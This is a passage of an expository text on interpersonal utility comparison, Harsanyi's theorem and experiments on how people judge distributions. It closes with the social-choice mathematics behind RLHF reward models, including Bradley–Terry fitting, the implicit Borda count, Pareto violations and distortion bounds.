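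Sen's method considers a range of exchange rates and accepts only the judgements that hold for all of them. Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility by 6 points and lowers Ben's by 2, and that one of Ben's points counts for between half and twice as much as one of Ann's. Ben's loss then equals between 1 and 4 of Ann's points. Ann's gain of 6 is larger in every case, so the policy is an improvement.

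If Ann gains only 3 points, her gain outweighs Ben's loss by 3 to 1 at the lowest exchange rate, but his loss outweighs her gain by 4 to 3 at the highest. The two states therefore remain unranked.

The method ranks more pairs as the range narrows, and it ranks every pair when the range is a single rate. As the range widens without limit, the method stops ranking conflict pairs, because a large enough weight on the loser can outweigh any gain. It then makes only the judgements of the strong Pareto criterion.

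*Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby, 1975) addresses how much comparability a particular judgement requires. If Ann gains 6 and Ben loses 2, we need to know only that his points count for less than three times as much as hers. If Ann gains 3 and Ben still loses 2, we need to know that his points count for less than one and a half times as much.

The method also gives a sensible answer for the divisions of 100 units. If utility is the square root of units, Ann loses 6.07 points and Ben gains 2.88 in a move from (50, 50) to (1, 99). Even if Ben's points count double, his gain equals only 5.76 of Ann's points, so the move makes things worse. In a move from (50, 50) to (49, 51), Ann loses 0.071 and Ben gains 0.070. These amounts are so close that the move remains unranked.

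The method still requires a reason for choosing the range. Someone who thinks Ben's points might count for ten times as much as Ann's will leave both moves unranked. Like the sum, the method also doesn't take account of utility levels, so it never ranks utilities of 5 and 5 above 10 and 0 if the range includes equal weights.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi arrived at a weighted sum in 1955 by considering choices that involve risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that if a person's choices between lotteries satisfy certain axioms of consistency, we can describe them as maximizing expected utility. For example, if Ann is indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, her utility for 25 units must be halfway between her utilities for nothing and 100. Using the square root of the number of units as her utility satisfies this condition, since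 it gives 0, 5 and 10.

Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is. He proved that social welfare must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. Adding the strong Pareto criterion makes all the weights positive.

Suppose one state gives Ann and Ben exactly the utilities they would expect from a coin toss between two other states. Both are indifferent between that state and the coin toss, so society must be too. Because society maximizes expected utility, the state's social value must be halfway between those of the other two. Similar reasoning applies to other odds, so social welfare must rise in fixed proportion to each person's utility.

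The theorem does not say what the weights are. Suppose that Ann's and Ben's utilities are the square roots of their units.

| Weights on Ann and Ben | Best division of 100 units |
|---|---|
| Equal | (50, 50) |
| Ann's is twice Ben's | (80, 20) |
| Ben's is about ten times Ann's | (1, 99) |

Every division that gives both people something is best for some pair of weights. Choosing the weights is therefore a judgement about distribution, and Harsanyi's assumptions do not settle it. Making the weights equal does not avoid the problem, because multiplying Ben's utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying his weight by ten.

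Harsanyi's answer was to imagine an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. The observer's expected utility is then the average utility of all the positions. But the observer has to decide how being Ben with 20 units compares with being Ann with 80.

Sen also objects that someone who maximizes a sum of utilities may still care about equality, because those utilities can already include that concern. Suppose someone judges Ann's and Ben's welfare to be 10 and 0 in x, and 5 and 2 in y, but prefers y because it is more equal. If this person's choices satisfy the axioms, we can represent them with other numbers, such as 10 and 0 in x and 7 and 4 in y, so that the sum favours y by 11 to 10.

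Sen argues in *Equality of What?* that if we scale people's utilities to reflect moral importance, utilitarianism becomes hard to dispute only because it then has so little content. Utilitarians have traditionally held that we should add up how well off people actually are, and Harsanyi's theorem does not establish that.

Others object to the assumption that society should maximize expected utility. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and would benefit equally from an indivisible prize. Giving it to Ann, giving it to Ben and tossing a coin all have the same expected total, so a weighted sum gives no reason to toss the coin. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that social choices may also depend on whether the process is fair.

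### Answers to Robbins

Choices between lotteries do not resolve Robbins's doubt. If Ben gets ten times as much satisfaction as Ann from everything, he will still choose the same lotteries she does. Arrow remained unconvinced decades later. Gerasimou (2020), in *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations*, quotes him asking in 1987, "What are those objects we are adding up?" Arrow did not object to adding them if there was something to add.

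Harsanyi replied that if he could not use a ticket to a Mozart concert, he would consider which of his friends would enjoy it most. The example shows that people make such comparisons and find them useful, but not that two people who disagreed about the friends could settle the matter.

Sen answers Robbins's doubt partly by citing the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can hardly understand other people's minds without comparing them with our own. Sen also points out that the comparisons need not be precise, because partial comparability is often enough. Robbins's doubt applies most strongly to exact comparisons, which few policy judgements need.

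Sen also replies that welfare comparisons need not be about mental states. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want little and take pleasure in small things, so even a perfect measure of their satisfaction would understate how deprived they are. One can instead compare incomes, the general-purpose resources that John Rawls called primary goods, or what people are able to do. Observers can check these facts, but they still have to decide which ones matter.

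Some recent work tries to derive comparisons between people from preferences alone. Gerasimou asks people whether they prefer a to b more than they prefer c to d, and uses the answers to rank each person's preferences from strongest to weakest. If Ann and Ben both prefer a to b, but this preference is higher on her list than on his, Gerasimou treats hers as stronger.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use the range of possible outcomes instead. They illustrate this with an example from Pearce about five children. Four get 1,001 toys in one state and 1,000 in another. The fifth dies in the first state and recovers from an illness in the second. Four of the five prefer the first state, which looks like a good reason to choose it if we know only how the children rank the two states.

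Peitler and Schlag add imaginary states in which each of the other children dies. They then set each child's utility to 0 in the worst state and 1 in the best. If the extra toy is worth a thousandth of this range, the four children together gain 0.004 from the first state, while the fifth loses almost 1, so the second state is clearly better.

This method follows from Harsanyi's assumptions, anonymity and a weaker form of independence. Under the weaker form, a rule can use preferences about unavailable states only if those states extend the range of outcomes for at least one person. If the ranking may instead change when the list of available options changes, the scale runs from the worst available option to the best.

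With a scale of this kind, changing one option can change how two others rank. Hall and colleagues give an example in which two people bear costs of 2 and 4 under the first option, 4 and 2 under the second, and 3 and 3 under the third. The first two options tie. If the costs of the third become 1 and 8, the first option beats the second, because a unit of cost is now a smaller part of the second person's range than of the first's. They warn that this leaves the ranking open to manipulation.

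Neither method helps Ben if he gets half as much welfare as Ann out of everything. His preferences would be in the same order as hers on Gerasimou's list, and his utilities would be identical to hers on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding up these utilities leads to an equal division, whereas leximin applied to actual welfare gives Ben 80 units.

In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) look for a unit of measurement outside anyone's mind. Their unit is a way of changing any state by a chosen amount. The change must benefit everyone, and making the same change to two states must never alter how anyone ranks them. We can then scale each person's utility so that one step of the change adds one point. With a common unit, the usual conditions again lead to ranking states by the sum of utilities.

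Several units can meet these conditions. Suppose Ann and Ben can each have any positive amount of a good, and each wants more of it. We can then choose a common unit and use it to rank the ways of dividing 100 units of the good between them.

| The common change | Resulting utilities for shares a and b | What the sum favours |
|---|---|---|
| Give each person one more unit | a and b | All divisions equally |
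| Give Ann one more unit and Ben two | a and b/2 | As much as possible for Ann |
| Increase both shares by the same proportion | log a and log b | (50, 50) |

All three are consistent with Ann's and Ben's preferences. Caradonna and Raines show that when expected-utility preferences are varied enough, the possible units lead to Harsanyi's weighted sums, sums on a 0-to-1 scale, the Nash product, or combinations of these. They do not claim to measure what anyone feels, and they accept that choosing among the units requires further economic or ethical reasons.

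Some groups have no common unit. For example, if Ann and Ben could only divide exactly 100 units, no change would benefit both of them. The common units in the table exist only because we can also consider other totals.

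## How people judge distributions in questionnaires and experiments

Choosing a common unit, a reference bundle or a set of weights requires a judgement about distribution. Researchers have asked people to make such judgements about simple cases, in questionnaires and in experiments with real money. By changing one detail at a time, they can find out which facts people use when the Pareto criterion does not rank the options.

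### Dividing grapefruit and avocados

In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith. In the first version, both men want the fruit only for a vitamin. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of it from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each fruit of either kind. They cannot trade afterwards.

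Respondents chose among five divisions, one of which gave each man six of each fruit. The other four gave Smith all the avocados and gave Jones 6, 8, 9 or 12 of the grapefruit, with the rest going to Smith. All four are better than the equal split by the strong Pareto criterion, since Jones has no use for avocados. But any two of the four form a conflict pair, because both men want more grapefruit.

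Of 163 respondents, 82 per cent gave Jones eight grapefruit, a division that provides each man with 800 milligrams. The Pareto extension rule treats the four Pareto-optimal divisions as equally good, so someone who agreed with it would have had no reason to favour this one.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then gave other groups the same question with a lower figure for Smith. The table shows the percentage who chose each division. A dash means that the division was not on the list.

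| Division | Smith gets 50 mg per fruit | 20 mg | 9.1 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of each fruit to each man | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| Jones gets 2 grapefruit, Smith the rest | – | – | 38 |
| Jones gets 4 grapefruit, Smith the rest | – | 82 | – |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 0 | 4 | 27 |
| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 82 | 7 | 6 |
| Jones gets 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 8 | – | – |
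| Jones gets 12 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 146 | 52 |

Jones always wants as many grapefruit as possible, and Smith always wants as many pieces of fruit as possible, so each man ranks the divisions the same way in all three columns. A rule based only on these rankings and on who gets which fruit must therefore choose the same division every time.

The lowest-fraction ranking is one such rule. If the reference bundle is all the fruit, the ranking always gives Jones eight grapefruit, because each man then finds his own bundle as good as two-thirds of the total. This was the most popular answer in the first column, but only 7 per cent chose it in the second. Knowing how strongly each man feels on his own private scale would not let a rule respond to the change either, since the change only multiplies all of Smith's numbers by a constant. To give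 Smith more when his body absorbs less, respondents had to compare his vitamin intake with Jones's.

The most popular division in each column gives both men the same amount of the vitamin, as leximin requires, but support for it falls when Jones must give up far more than Smith gains. When Smith gets 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, equality means giving Jones two grapefruit instead of six, so Jones loses 400 milligrams and Smith gains only 36. Most respondents then chose an unequal division, although the equal one was still the most popular single option.

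### The same numbers in a different story

In another version, Jones and Smith differ in their tastes. Jones will pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, while Smith will pay up to 50 cents a pound for either fruit. In a third version, they differ only in their beliefs. Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, Smith believes that each contains 50, and nobody knows the true amounts. The numbers are the same as in the first version, but respondents gave different answers, again shown in percentages.

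| Division | Needs | Tastes | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of each fruit to each man | 8 | 9 | 34 |
| Jones gets 6 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Jones gets 8 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 82 | 28 | 51 |
| Jones gets 9 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 8 | 24 | 4 |
| Jones gets 12 grapefruit, Smith the rest | 2 | 35 | 7 |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 122 | 145 |

Most respondents were willing to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism, but few would do so because he didn't like fruit very much. When the difference was one of taste, the largest group gave Jones all the grapefruit, which maximizes the total amount the two would pay. The contrast grew when the most Smith would pay fell to 20 cents. Of 102 respondents, 47 per cent then gave Jones all 12 grapefruit, 28 per cent gave him eight, 7 per cent gave him six and 12 per cent split both fruits equally. Only 6 per cent gave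 him four, the division that 82 per cent had chosen when Smith's body absorbed 20 milligrams per fruit.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel conclude that a distribution rule must use more information than people's utilities. One could reply that a milligram of a vitamin and a dollar someone is willing to pay are different measures of welfare, so respondents may have applied one rule to different estimates of how well off each man would be. Under either interpretation, respondents used information that the men's preference orderings do not contain.

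The equal split was much more popular when only beliefs differed. A good argument for it is that the fruits' actual contents are the same for both men. But both men would prefer to give Jones nine grapefruit and Smith everything else, so the third of respondents who chose the equal split chose a division that is worse by the Pareto criterion. In defence of this choice, Yaari and Bar-Hillel suggest that Jones might turn down the other division if he cares about Smith, because he believes it would cut Smith's intake from 600 milligrams to 300.

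To avoid this complication, they asked 62 people how to divide an estate worth $1,000 between two brothers who are not on speaking terms. One brother is convinced the estate is worth $1,200, and the other is convinced it is worth $800. Fifty-two per cent gave each brother $500, and 48 per cent gave $600 to the first and $400 to the second, so that each would believe he had received half.

A final version tested whether the possible levels of benefit are enough to determine a just division. Jones now needs one vitamin, found only in grapefruit, and a smaller amount of another, found only in avocados. Smith needs only the one in avocados. Yaari and Bar-Hillel chose the quantities so that the two men could reach the same combinations of benefit as in the first version. Of 110 respondents, 38 per cent chose the combination that gives Jones 1,200 units of benefit and Smith 600, compared with 2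 per cent in the first version. Support for 800 each fell from 82 to 37 per cent. This may be because Smith now has no use for grapefruit, so the men compete only for avocados, and the division that gives them 1,200 and 600 splits the avocados equally. The list also omitted one of the original combinations by mistake, but this is a less likely explanation because only 8 per cent had chosen that combination before.

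Most of the respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University, aged 18 to 23, who answered a single question at the end of their entrance exam. They may have treated it as a puzzle with a correct answer. The list of options also stated how much of the vitamin each man would get, which made equal amounts easy to spot. But people at relaxed public lectures gave much the same answers, as did economists in Israel and the United States who answered the first question. The ease of spotting equal amounts also cannot explain why most respondents rejected them in the 9.1-milligram version.

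### Choices with money at stake

Critics often object that questionnaires give people no incentive to answer carefully, as Herreiner and Puppe (2007) acknowledge when introducing one of their own. Yaari and Bar-Hillel had no evidence that their respondents would make the same choices in real life. Other researchers have therefore paid participants according to the divisions they choose.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, ran 29 games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In two of the games, one participant chose how much two others would get. The chooser also received a fixed sum but did not learn the amount until the end, which made it harder to compare the others' payoffs with their own.

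| Choice for the other two people | Share choosing the unequal option | Number of choosers |
|---|---|---|
| (400, 400) or (750, 375) | 54% | 24 |
| (400, 400) or (1200, 0) | 18% | 22 |

In both games, the unequal option is better for the first person and worse for the second. A neutral rule must therefore favour the same person in both, but the participants treated a small loss differently from a total one. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

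Some people also gave up some of their own money to increase the total. When participants could have 400 units each, or take 375 themselves and give the other person 750, about half chose the second option. But when they could keep 400 and give the other person 750 at no cost to themselves, 31 per cent of 26 participants still chose 400 each. They violated the strong Pareto criterion to avoid falling behind.

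Charness and Rabin compared several explanations of these choices. In one model, people want everyone to have more but give extra weight to whoever has less. In another, people dislike differences between their own payoff and the other person's. In the simplest two-person games, the first model was consistent with 97 per cent of the 232 choices and the second with 75 per cent. The first model is harder to contradict because it is compatible with more of the available options. But it also did better when they counted only the games where a model allowed a single answer, correctly predicting 54 of 62 choices, while the second model predicted 49 of 106.

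Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments*, separated these motives further. Their 586 participants, attending introductory economics lectures in Berlin, each saw three ways of dividing German marks among three people. In most versions, they chose an option before learning which person they would be, knowing that their choice would count only if they became person 2. In the versions below, person 2 received the same amount under every option, so participants had no self-interested reason to choose one over another.

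| Version | Best for person 3 | Middle option | Best for person 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping person 3 raises the total | (8.2, 5.6, 4.6): 84% | (8.8, 5.6, 3.6): 10% | (9.4, 5.6, 2.6): 6% |
| Helping person 3 lowers the total | (7.4, 6.4, 3.8): 37% | (8.4, 6.4, 3.2): 24% | (9.4, 6.4, 2.6): 40% |
| Person 2 is the richest | (5, 12, 4): 53% | (8, 12, 3): 20% | (11, 12, 2): 27% |
| Person 2 is the poorest | (8, 4, 7): 33% | (11, 4, 6): 7% | (14, 4, 5): 60% |

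If all three people care only about their own money, each ranks the options the same way in every version, but the participants' choices varied with the size of the gains and losses. In the first row, the option on the left gives person 3 two marks more than the option on the right and costs person 1 1.2 marks, and 84 per cent chose it. In the second row these amounts are reversed, and 37 per cent chose the left option.

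Participants' choices also depended on who was worst off. In each of the last two rows, the option on the left gives person 1 six marks less than the option on the right, and person 3 two marks more. More than half of the participants chose the left option when person 3 was the poorest of the three, but only a third did when person 2 was. Each version had only 30 participants, but the difference was statistically significant.

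Engelmann and Strobel also pooled results from all the versions that used the same procedure. The odds that someone would choose an option rose by a factor of about 1.2 for each extra mark in the total, and by about 1.5 for each extra mark for the worst-off person. Two measures of inequality between the chooser and the others explained little more. In the last row, 60 per cent chose the most unequal option, which also counts against a general preference for equality.

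One of those measures came from a theory by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who defended it with Michael Naef in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*. They object that the Berlin participants were students of economics and business, who choose a field where efficiency is valued and learn in their first semester that it is desirable. They report that people from other backgrounds care much less about the total. In an October 2004 draft they claimed that the Berlin result relied on this difference, but in a later version they claimed only that it relied partly on it.

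Economics training does not seem to be the whole explanation. Most of Charness and Rabin's participants in Barcelona studied economics or business, while those in Berkeley came from a broader range of subjects. Yet 48 per cent in Barcelona and 50 per cent in Berkeley gave up 25 units so that the other person could gain 350. Nearly all of them were university students, so we cannot infer from this comparison how much weight the wider public gives to the total.

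Participants may also have cared more about the other two people because they might have ended up in either position. To test this, Engelmann and Strobel repeated two of the versions with fixed roles. The number of people who chose the largest total fell by a sixth, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

John Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. He expected them to favour the worst-off, while Harsanyi expected them to maximize the overall benefit. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested this in five online studies with 2,508 participants, excluding 407 who failed a comprehension test.

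Each participant joined a group of four who earned money by harvesting trees, some in dense fields and some in sparse ones. The other three members were bots, although in four of the studies the researchers presented them as people. An AI assistant would help the group, and the participant chose one of two principles for it to follow. The assistant could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those in the dense fields, or it could collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Some participants chose before learning which field they would have, and the rest chose afterwards.

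Just under 75 per cent of those behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, according to a chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers. The table shows how much the veil increased the odds of this choice, meaning the number of people who made it divided by the number who did not.

| Study | Participants recruited | Odds multiplied by |
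|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| Same version, larger sample | 890 | 2.6 |
| Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| Participants knew that the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| Neutral labels for the principles | 235 | No significant effect |

The two large studies give the most reliable estimates. The figure of 9.3 comes from a small sample and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 37.6.

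The last study replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", while still showing participants bar charts of the results. Weidinger and colleagues take the result to mean that people need a verbal description to prompt moral reasoning. But the original description mentioned "the players who are most disadvantaged", and some participants may have responded to the sympathetic wording rather than to the distribution. The sample was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

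After the harvest, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. They were most interested in people who had benefited from their first choice but would now do better under the other principle. In the larger of the two basic studies, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept to that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among those who had chosen to maximize the harvest, 29 per cent of those behind the veil and 33 per cent of those who had known their position kept to their choice. These figures may overstate how firmly people would hold to a principle, since the second choice did not affect their pay.

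People might choose to help the worst-off because they fear ending up in that position themselves, but in the first study attitudes to risk explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil. Political views explained even less. Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing and seeing the results, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds.

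The studies also could not detect support for a compromise, because they offered only two principles. Weidinger and colleagues note that people in earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and others favoured guaranteeing everyone a minimum and otherwise maximizing the total.

### From people's judgements to principles

Yaari and Bar-Hillel used their results to test theories of justice. They followed a method Rawls called "reflective equilibrium", in which we adjust our principles to fit our judgements about particular cases, and sometimes the reverse. If 82 per cent of people reject the result of applying a rule, the rule's defenders should explain why those people are mistaken. Yaari and Bar-Hillel accept that such an explanation may sometimes succeed, in which case we should keep the rule and give up the judgement.

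Agreement alone does not show which judgements are right. In a caste society, nearly everyone surveyed might believe that the higher castes deserve more. Weidinger and colleagues likewise say that their evidence can inform the choice of principles for AI but cannot decide it. A veil of ignorance prevents people from favouring their own position, but it would not remove a prejudice that everyone shares. When opinion divides almost evenly, as it did over the brothers' estate, even someone willing to follow the majority gets little guidance.

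## Mathematical results on AI systems trained on many people's preferences

Developers of AI systems often ask people to compare pairs of outputs, then train the system on all the answers together. They rarely ask which principle of distribution the system should follow. The training therefore combines many people's preferences by a rule that no one stated, and researchers have since worked out what that rule is.

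### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), describes how it works for language models. The developer collects two responses to the same prompt and asks an annotator which is better. After many such comparisons, the developer fits a *reward model*, which gives every response a numerical score. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

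To fit the scores, developers usually use the *Bradley–Terry model*. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two responses, the probability that an annotator chooses x is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scored response has a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95 per cent chance. The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. This method treats all annotators as if they had the same scores in mind and disagreed only by chance.

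Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators always choose x and 40 always choose y. The best fit sets the probability of choosing x to 0.6, so the reward gap between x and y is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether the 40 find x slightly worse than y or x does them serious harm, because they choose y every time.

The last stage of training can magnify this gap. In theory, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(s·r), where r is the reward and s is the strength of the training, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If x and y were equally likely at first, the probability that the model produces x is 60 per cent when s is 1 and 98 per cent when s is 10.

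### What noisy choices reveal

Real annotators are not perfectly consistent. If they choose less consistently when they care less, their pooled choices contain some information about strength of preference. Suppose each annotator follows their own Bradley–Terry model, and call the difference between their utilities for x and y their gap.

| Gap for the 60 | Gap for the 40 | Choices for x | Fitted reward gap | Average gap |
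|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3 | 35% | −0.62 | −1.08 |
| 0.2 | −30 | 33% | −0.71 | −11.88 |
| 2 | −30 | 53% | 0.11 | −10.80 |

In the first row, the 60 barely prefer x and choose it only 55 per cent of the time, while the 40 choose y 95 per cent of the time. Y therefore gets the higher reward score, and it also has the higher average utility. In the second row, the minority's loss is ten times larger, but the fitted gap hardly changes, because people who already choose y 95 per cent of the time can't choose it much more often. In the third row, the majority prefers x strongly enough to choose it 88 per cent of the time, and x wins. Once the majority's gap is above ln 5, or about 1.6, x wins however much the minority loses.

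Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give a similar example in which 70 per cent of users gain one unit from an option and 30 per cent lose a large amount. The fitted reward favours the option no matter how large the loss. They also show that, under simplifying assumptions about the data, pooled training weights people by the variance of their choices. Someone who chooses x 55 per cent of the time has a variance of about 0.25, so they count for more than someone with a stronger preference who chooses it 5 per cent of the time and has a variance of about 0.05.

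They propose fitting the rewards to agree with as many choices as possible, regardless of the size of the reward gaps. This method recovers the ranking by average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation of real users, it reduced disagreement with the average ranking from 12 to 8 per cent. But utilities are not symmetric when a minority has far more at stake than everyone else. In the third row of the table, the method also favours x.

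Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 units, and each always chooses the division that gives them more. Any comparison between two divisions that use all 100 units then splits evenly, so the reward model ties all 101 of these divisions, as the Pareto extension rule does. Suppose instead that their choices are noisy and their utility is the square root of their units. When the reward model is fitted to one pair at a time, the reward for (50, 50) is 0.0004 higher than for (49, 51) and 0.10 higher than for (1, 99), so the large shift now counts as much worse than the small one.

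This depends on the choices being noisy enough. If every difference in utility affects Ann's and Ben's choices ten times as strongly, the gap is 0.003 for the one-unit shift and practically zero for the large shift. The large shift's gap vanishes because Ann always rejects (1, 99) and Ben always chooses it, so their choices cancel out. The reward model then treats the one-unit shift as more serious than the large one.

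These calculations also assume that the same difference in utility makes everyone's choices equally consistent. If Ben's preferences are no stronger than Ann's but he answers more carefully, his will look stronger. The calculations use consistency of choice as the common unit of welfare, and we cannot determine from the comparisons whether equal consistency reflects equal differences in welfare for both of them.

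### The voting rule inside a reward model

With more than two responses, the reward model behaves like a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard RLHF implicitly follows the *Borda count*, the points system in Arrow's election example. If the model can give any response any score and there are enough comparisons, it ranks responses by how often a random annotator prefers them to a random alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

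The Borda count satisfies the Pareto criterion but violates independence, so a third response can affect how two others rank. Suppose that 60 annotators rank three responses x, y, z and 40 rank them y, z, x, where z is a clumsy paraphrase of y. If only x and y are compared, x wins by 60 to 40. With z included, x wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, while y wins 40 per cent of those with x and all of those with z, an average of 70 per cent, so y now gets the higher reward.

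Including z makes the 40 annotators' preference for y over x look stronger, because they rank z between the two. That inference might be reasonable if someone had chosen z to measure strength of preference, but z may be in the data only because a language model tends to repeat itself. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have shown how to give less weight to responses that resemble many others, but the developer then has to decide which responses count as similar.

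Halpern and colleagues note that many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair of responses before fitting the rewards. The reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, regardless of the size of each majority. In this example x wins again, because a majority prefers it to both y and z.

### When the reward model contradicts everyone

A reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it has to calculate scores from features of the responses. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can violate the Pareto criterion. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the model can score one response above another that every annotator prefers. This holds for the Bradley–Terry model and many similar fitting methods.

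*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens. In Ge's example, responses have two features, and annotators fall into two groups. The first group likes both features equally, while the second dislikes the first feature and doesn't care about the other. Three responses have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The two groups rank these responses in opposite orders, and for suitable group sizes, the best-fitting reward depends only on the first feature.

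Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each response. Suppose the copy of (0, 0) is (−0.01, 0.02). The first group prefers the copy because it gains more of the second feature than it loses of the first. The second group prefers it because the copy has less of the first feature. But the reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature, so it ranks the copy below (0, 0).

The fitting method penalizes large reward gaps where annotators disagree, which limits how far apart the rewards can be. It therefore mainly fits comparisons between very different responses, with little influence from comparisons between near-copies. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem remains for some more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and some small neural networks. But they also prove that the Pareto criterion holds for weighted sums in an idealized case, where the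 comparisons point evenly in all directions and the compared responses are always equally far apart.

Violations of this kind require all annotators to agree, which is rare when there are hundreds of them. The violations may matter more if the "annotators" are read, as Hollender and Kraiczy suggest, as principles that a developer wants responses to follow, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One response could then be less helpful and more harmful than another and still receive a higher reward. The theorems establish that such cases exist, but not how often they occur in deployed systems.

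### How much average utility can training lose?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how well these methods serve the average user. It defines a method's *distortion* as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of the highest achievable average utility.

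The analysis assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1, that the number of users providing comparisons is unlimited, and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. A parameter β, the same for everyone, measures how strongly utility affects choice. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can have a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

| β | How often people choose an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Share of the best average that a method can guarantee |
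|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee gets worse as people's choices become more reliable. To see why, suppose that β is 5. One person in 100 gets a utility of 1 from option y and nothing from any other option. The other 99 get nothing from y and about 0.004 from each of the other options. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the data don't distinguish y from the other options. If there are many options, a method that relies on these data will probably pick one with an average utility of 0.0039 instead of y, which has an average of 0.01.

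*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mixture, instead of fitting a reward to each response. In the 60/40 example it always produces x. When three people share 100 units and majority preferences run in a cycle through (50, 50, 0), (0, 60, 40) and (40, 0, 60), it chooses each division a third of the time. The three people get 30, 36.7 and 33.3 units on average, but each division leaves one of them with nothing.

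RLHF does worse by this measure. Without the penalty for changing the model's original behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at least about β and at most a constant multiple of β². With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF as a "decent utilitarian aligner". Nika Haghtalab worked on both the reply and the original study. The reply analyses a version of RLHF that limits the size of the fitted rewards, and focuses on the mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the model would have produced before training. The paraphrase example suggests that this mismatch could matter, because comparisons with z raise the reward of y even if the model would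 hardly ever produce z.

Both sides in this dispute measure success by average utility, so neither result shows who benefits. A policy that gives 90 people a utility of 1 and the other 10 a utility of 0 reaches 90 per cent of the highest conceivable average. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) looks for guarantees that hold for particular groups as well as for the whole population.

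Taking equality into account requires richer data than one comparison per annotator. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the product of everyone's utilities is higher for the first response. One comparison per annotator can't separate these cases, because a population that is indifferent between two responses splits its choices the same way as one whose halves have strong opposing preferences. Under some further assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to infer how preferences vary across the population. The time people take to decide can also help, because it gives information about how strongly they feel.

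### Why Pareto optimality does not give a system its objective

A developer could avoid weighing people's interests by requiring only that the system's *policy*, its rule for what to do in each situation, be Pareto-optimal for the users. In the example of Ann and Ben's 100 units, this would rule out only divisions that waste some of the units.

The same problem arises when a system makes many separate decisions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, a model can be described by its effects on people's welfare, and different objectives select different points from the same set of possible effects.

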